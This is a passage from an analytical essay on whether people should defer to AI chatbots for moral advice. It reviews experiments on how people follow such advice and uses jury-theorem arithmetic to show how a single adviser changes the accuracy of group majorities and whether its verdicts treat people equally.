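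In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points in the recommended direction. Adding good reasons did not significantly increase this effect, and advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it "seems good enough" and has no obvious faults.

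This reading is plausible, but reasons may have had a small effect that the third study could not detect. The average movement across the first two groups was 8.4 points, which implies about 10 points with good reasons. A bare recommendation may also prompt people to think of their own reasons, especially when the text repeats that the laptop could sell for $300, in which case they would be taking inspiration from the advice rather than deferring to it. Either way, participants rejected advice with absurd reasons, but that would not protect them from a model that gives the same wrong verdict in sensible prose every time.

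Other studies also find that AI and human advice have similar influence. Wolff's doctoral dissertation reports four studies that found no meaningful difference between the two. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as an expert's, though it did not affect some kinds of decisions, especially those based on negative emotions. People who worried more about being wrong followed both kinds of advice more readily, and this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. Someone who consults a model because she doubts her own judgment may therefore be especially likely to adopt its mistakes.

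### When people can see that an adviser is steady

People notice steadiness when researchers show it to them. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies, with 2,604 people in the UK, on how far people trust human and AI advisers. The last study comes closest to comparing steadiness with correctness. Its 377 participants read three versions of a story in which an armed man has planted explosives in an office and will cancel the explosion only if James kills a colleague. They also saw how four advisers answered whether James should do it.

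| Adviser | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | No | No | No |
| Always accepts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to numbers | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to the agent's sex | No | Yes | No |

Participants most trusted the adviser that always refused and least trusted the one that responded to the agent's sex. Myers and Everett conclude that people trust consistent advisers more than those that change their verdicts, even for a good reason. This conclusion is a little too strong, because trust in the adviser that always accepted did not differ significantly from trust in the one that responded to numbers. Participants seem to have cared about what a consistent adviser recommended as well as its consistency.

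Myers and Everett say that participants agreed least with the adviser that always accepted, yet trusted it more than the one that responded to the agent's sex. But their statistical summary puts the second adviser lowest on agreement, so it is unclear whether participants trusted a steady adviser over one they thought was right more often.

In the first two studies, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones that gave the same advice. Even when they agreed with an AI adviser, they were less confident that they would agree with it next time. Everett comments in the University of Kent's *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions* that trust depends on whether an adviser fits people's values and expectations, as well as on its accuracy and consistency. However, distrust does little to protect people from an AI's errors. According to a summary of *Trust in artificial moral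 advisors across cultures* (2026), which covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, people generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI advice.

High ratings don't show that advice is correct. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Dillion and others in which people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a newspaper ethicist's. Style can affect such comparisons, so in a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of the ethicist's writing before asking it for advice. This makes the comparison fairer, but people are still rating how good the advice seems.

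### What a single user can observe

The participants in the office study saw each adviser's answers to all three versions side by side, but a user normally describes her problem once and gets one answer. The participants who read ChatGPT's contradictory advice were in the same position as that user, since each saw only one answer and could not know that ChatGPT had given others the opposite advice.

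A user could test the model herself, but a few attempts would tell her little. If the model's flip rate is d and she asks about n cases in two wordings each, the chance that she sees no change of verdict is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If a model's moral verdict changes with the framing in 20% of cases, a user who tests three cases has a 51% chance of seeing no change. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, she would need to test 59 cases and see no change in any of them. She would also have to use a separate conversation for each framing, because a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation.

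Users who compare answers can discover that a chatbot's moral advice changes with the framing. Suppose two flatmates quarrel over a broken television, and each describes the quarrel to the same chatbot from her own side. If it tells each that the other should pay, they will find out as soon as they talk. But someone who asks about a private matter has nobody to compare answers with.

Most users therefore have to rely on published tests, which help only if they cover the framings that matter to the user, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel. Even then, knowing the results may not change the user's behaviour much. The participants who had just received useless advice from an AI system still followed its next recommendation, despite this direct evidence against it.

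### When everyone follows one adviser

An adviser unaffected by wording also changes how mistakes are spread across a group. When people judge for themselves, some hear a case in wording that makes the act sound worse and others in wording that makes it sound better, so their mistakes partly cancel out in a vote. If they all follow one adviser, its mistake appears in every vote and doesn't cancel out.

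The difference can be large. Suppose that 101 people vote on a yes-or-no moral question, that each is right 60% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least 51 are right is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101 ≈ 98%

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. On average about 61 will be right, so the majority is wrong only when the number who are right falls more than 10 below that average, which rarely happens. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem.

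Now suppose that all 101 people follow an adviser that is right 70% of the time. They are either all right or all wrong.

| | Judging independently | Following the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person is wrong | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that the majority is wrong | 2% | 30% |

Deferring to the adviser makes each person more accurate but makes the group's majority much less accurate. Which result matters depends on the decision. If each person is deciding whether to report her own brother, deference reduces the total number of mistakes. If the group is voting on a law, deference makes a bad law 15 times as likely. A person who accepts Enoch's argument for reducing the risk of wronging others could therefore have reason to follow the adviser in her own affairs and ignore it when she votes.

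This can happen even if some of the group don't defer to the adviser. In the next table, some of the 101 people follow the adviser and the rest judge independently.

| Number who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 11 | 93% |
| 21 | 79% |
| 31 | 71% |
| 101 | 70% |

Once 31 people follow the adviser, the majority is barely more reliable than the adviser alone. In the footbridge experiment, ChatGPT's answer determined the verdicts of at least 38% of the participants counted. Most people changed their minds much less about laptops and used cars, so this level of influence may be unusual. But *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* notes that users were sending ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, and warns that any moral leaning it has could affect society as a whole.

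### Errors that people already share

The 98% figure depends on independence, and human moral mistakes are not independent. People grow up with the same customs, follow the same religions and read the same news. Suppose that the 101 people share a prejudice that affects 20% of questions. On those questions each person is right only 20% of the time, and on the rest each is right 70% of the time. Their average is still 60%, because

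0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6

The majority is now almost always wrong on the first kind of question and almost always right on the second, so it is right about 80% of the time overall. This is still better than the adviser's 70%, but an adviser that was right 85% of the time would beat it.

People can also share a framing. Suppose 20 of the 101 people always follow the wording, and the other 81 are each right 60% of the time regardless of the wording. The table shows how often the majority is right when those 20 judge for themselves and when they follow the steady adviser.

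| Wording that people hear | The 20 follow the wording | The 20 follow the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Half hear each wording | 97% | 80% |
| All hear the misleading wording | 33% | 80% |
| All hear the helpful wording | Nearly 100% | 80% |

Framing invariance is most useful to a group when everyone has heard the same description of the case. If one newspaper headline reaches everyone and is equally likely to mislead or help, the majority is right about 67% of the time without the adviser and 80% with it. If people hear different wordings, the votes swayed by wording cancel out, and the adviser makes the majority less likely to be right.

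These examples assume that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the public's. But a model trained on people's writing may share their prejudices. If it does, following its advice would leave those prejudices in place and reduce the variety that remains in people's moral views.

Using several advisers would help if they made different mistakes. If 101 people split evenly among three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, and everyone followed their adviser, the majority would be right whenever at least two advisers were, or about 78% of the time. Three models trained on much the same texts would help less.

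### Finding and correcting a uniform error

A defender of the single adviser can reply that a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct. If thousands of care workers each have their own mistaken view of when to lie to a patient, someone has to notice and correct each mistake. If they all follow one model, testers can examine its verdicts directly, and a single update changes the advice everyone receives.

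An error that a model repeats across many cases is easier to correct, provided people can recognise it as a mistake. If a model misreads a date and advises a landlord to evict a tenant who has paid her rent, the tenant can produce the receipt, and the developer can then look for the same fault in other cases. People who dispute a moral verdict have no such evidence. Those most likely to question the verdict have reached a different one themselves, so as more people adopt the model's answer, fewer remain to object.

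Users may keep a mistaken moral view even after the developer corrects the model. Most participants in the 2022 experiment by Krügel and colleagues believed they would have judged the same way without ChatGPT's advice. A user who thinks she would have held a view anyway has no reason to revise it when she hears that the model has changed. Krügel and colleagues also warn that this influence gives developers considerable power over users' moral judgments. A developer can introduce a mistake for all users at once, just as it can correct one.

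### Treating like cases alike

A framing-invariant model may have another merit even when its verdicts are wrong. Suppose two council tenants owe the same rent because each lost work while caring for a sick child. One writes a moving letter, and the other fills in the form with a few blunt phrases. An official swayed by the wording might evict only the second. The model would give both the same answer, so whether they kept their homes would not depend on how well they write.

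Equal treatment matters even if nobody knows how lenient the council should be. Both tenants depend on the same institution, and each can object if it treats her worse than the other for no relevant reason. But the council could treat them equally by evicting both. If both deserve to stay, evicting them on the consistent model's advice wrongs two tenants, whereas the inconsistent official wrongs only one. The second tenant gains nothing from the first tenant's eviction, so equality alone seems a poor reason to prefer the model.

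Invariance to wording doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a model might ignore how a letter is written and still judge tenants with foreign names more harshly.

The argument from equal treatment is strongest for institutions that make many similar decisions, and much weaker for someone who wants advice about her own mother. It also doesn't require anyone to believe the model's verdicts. A council could use a steady model because it treats applicants alike, as it might use a published points system, even if its officials still argued about whether the rules were too harsh.
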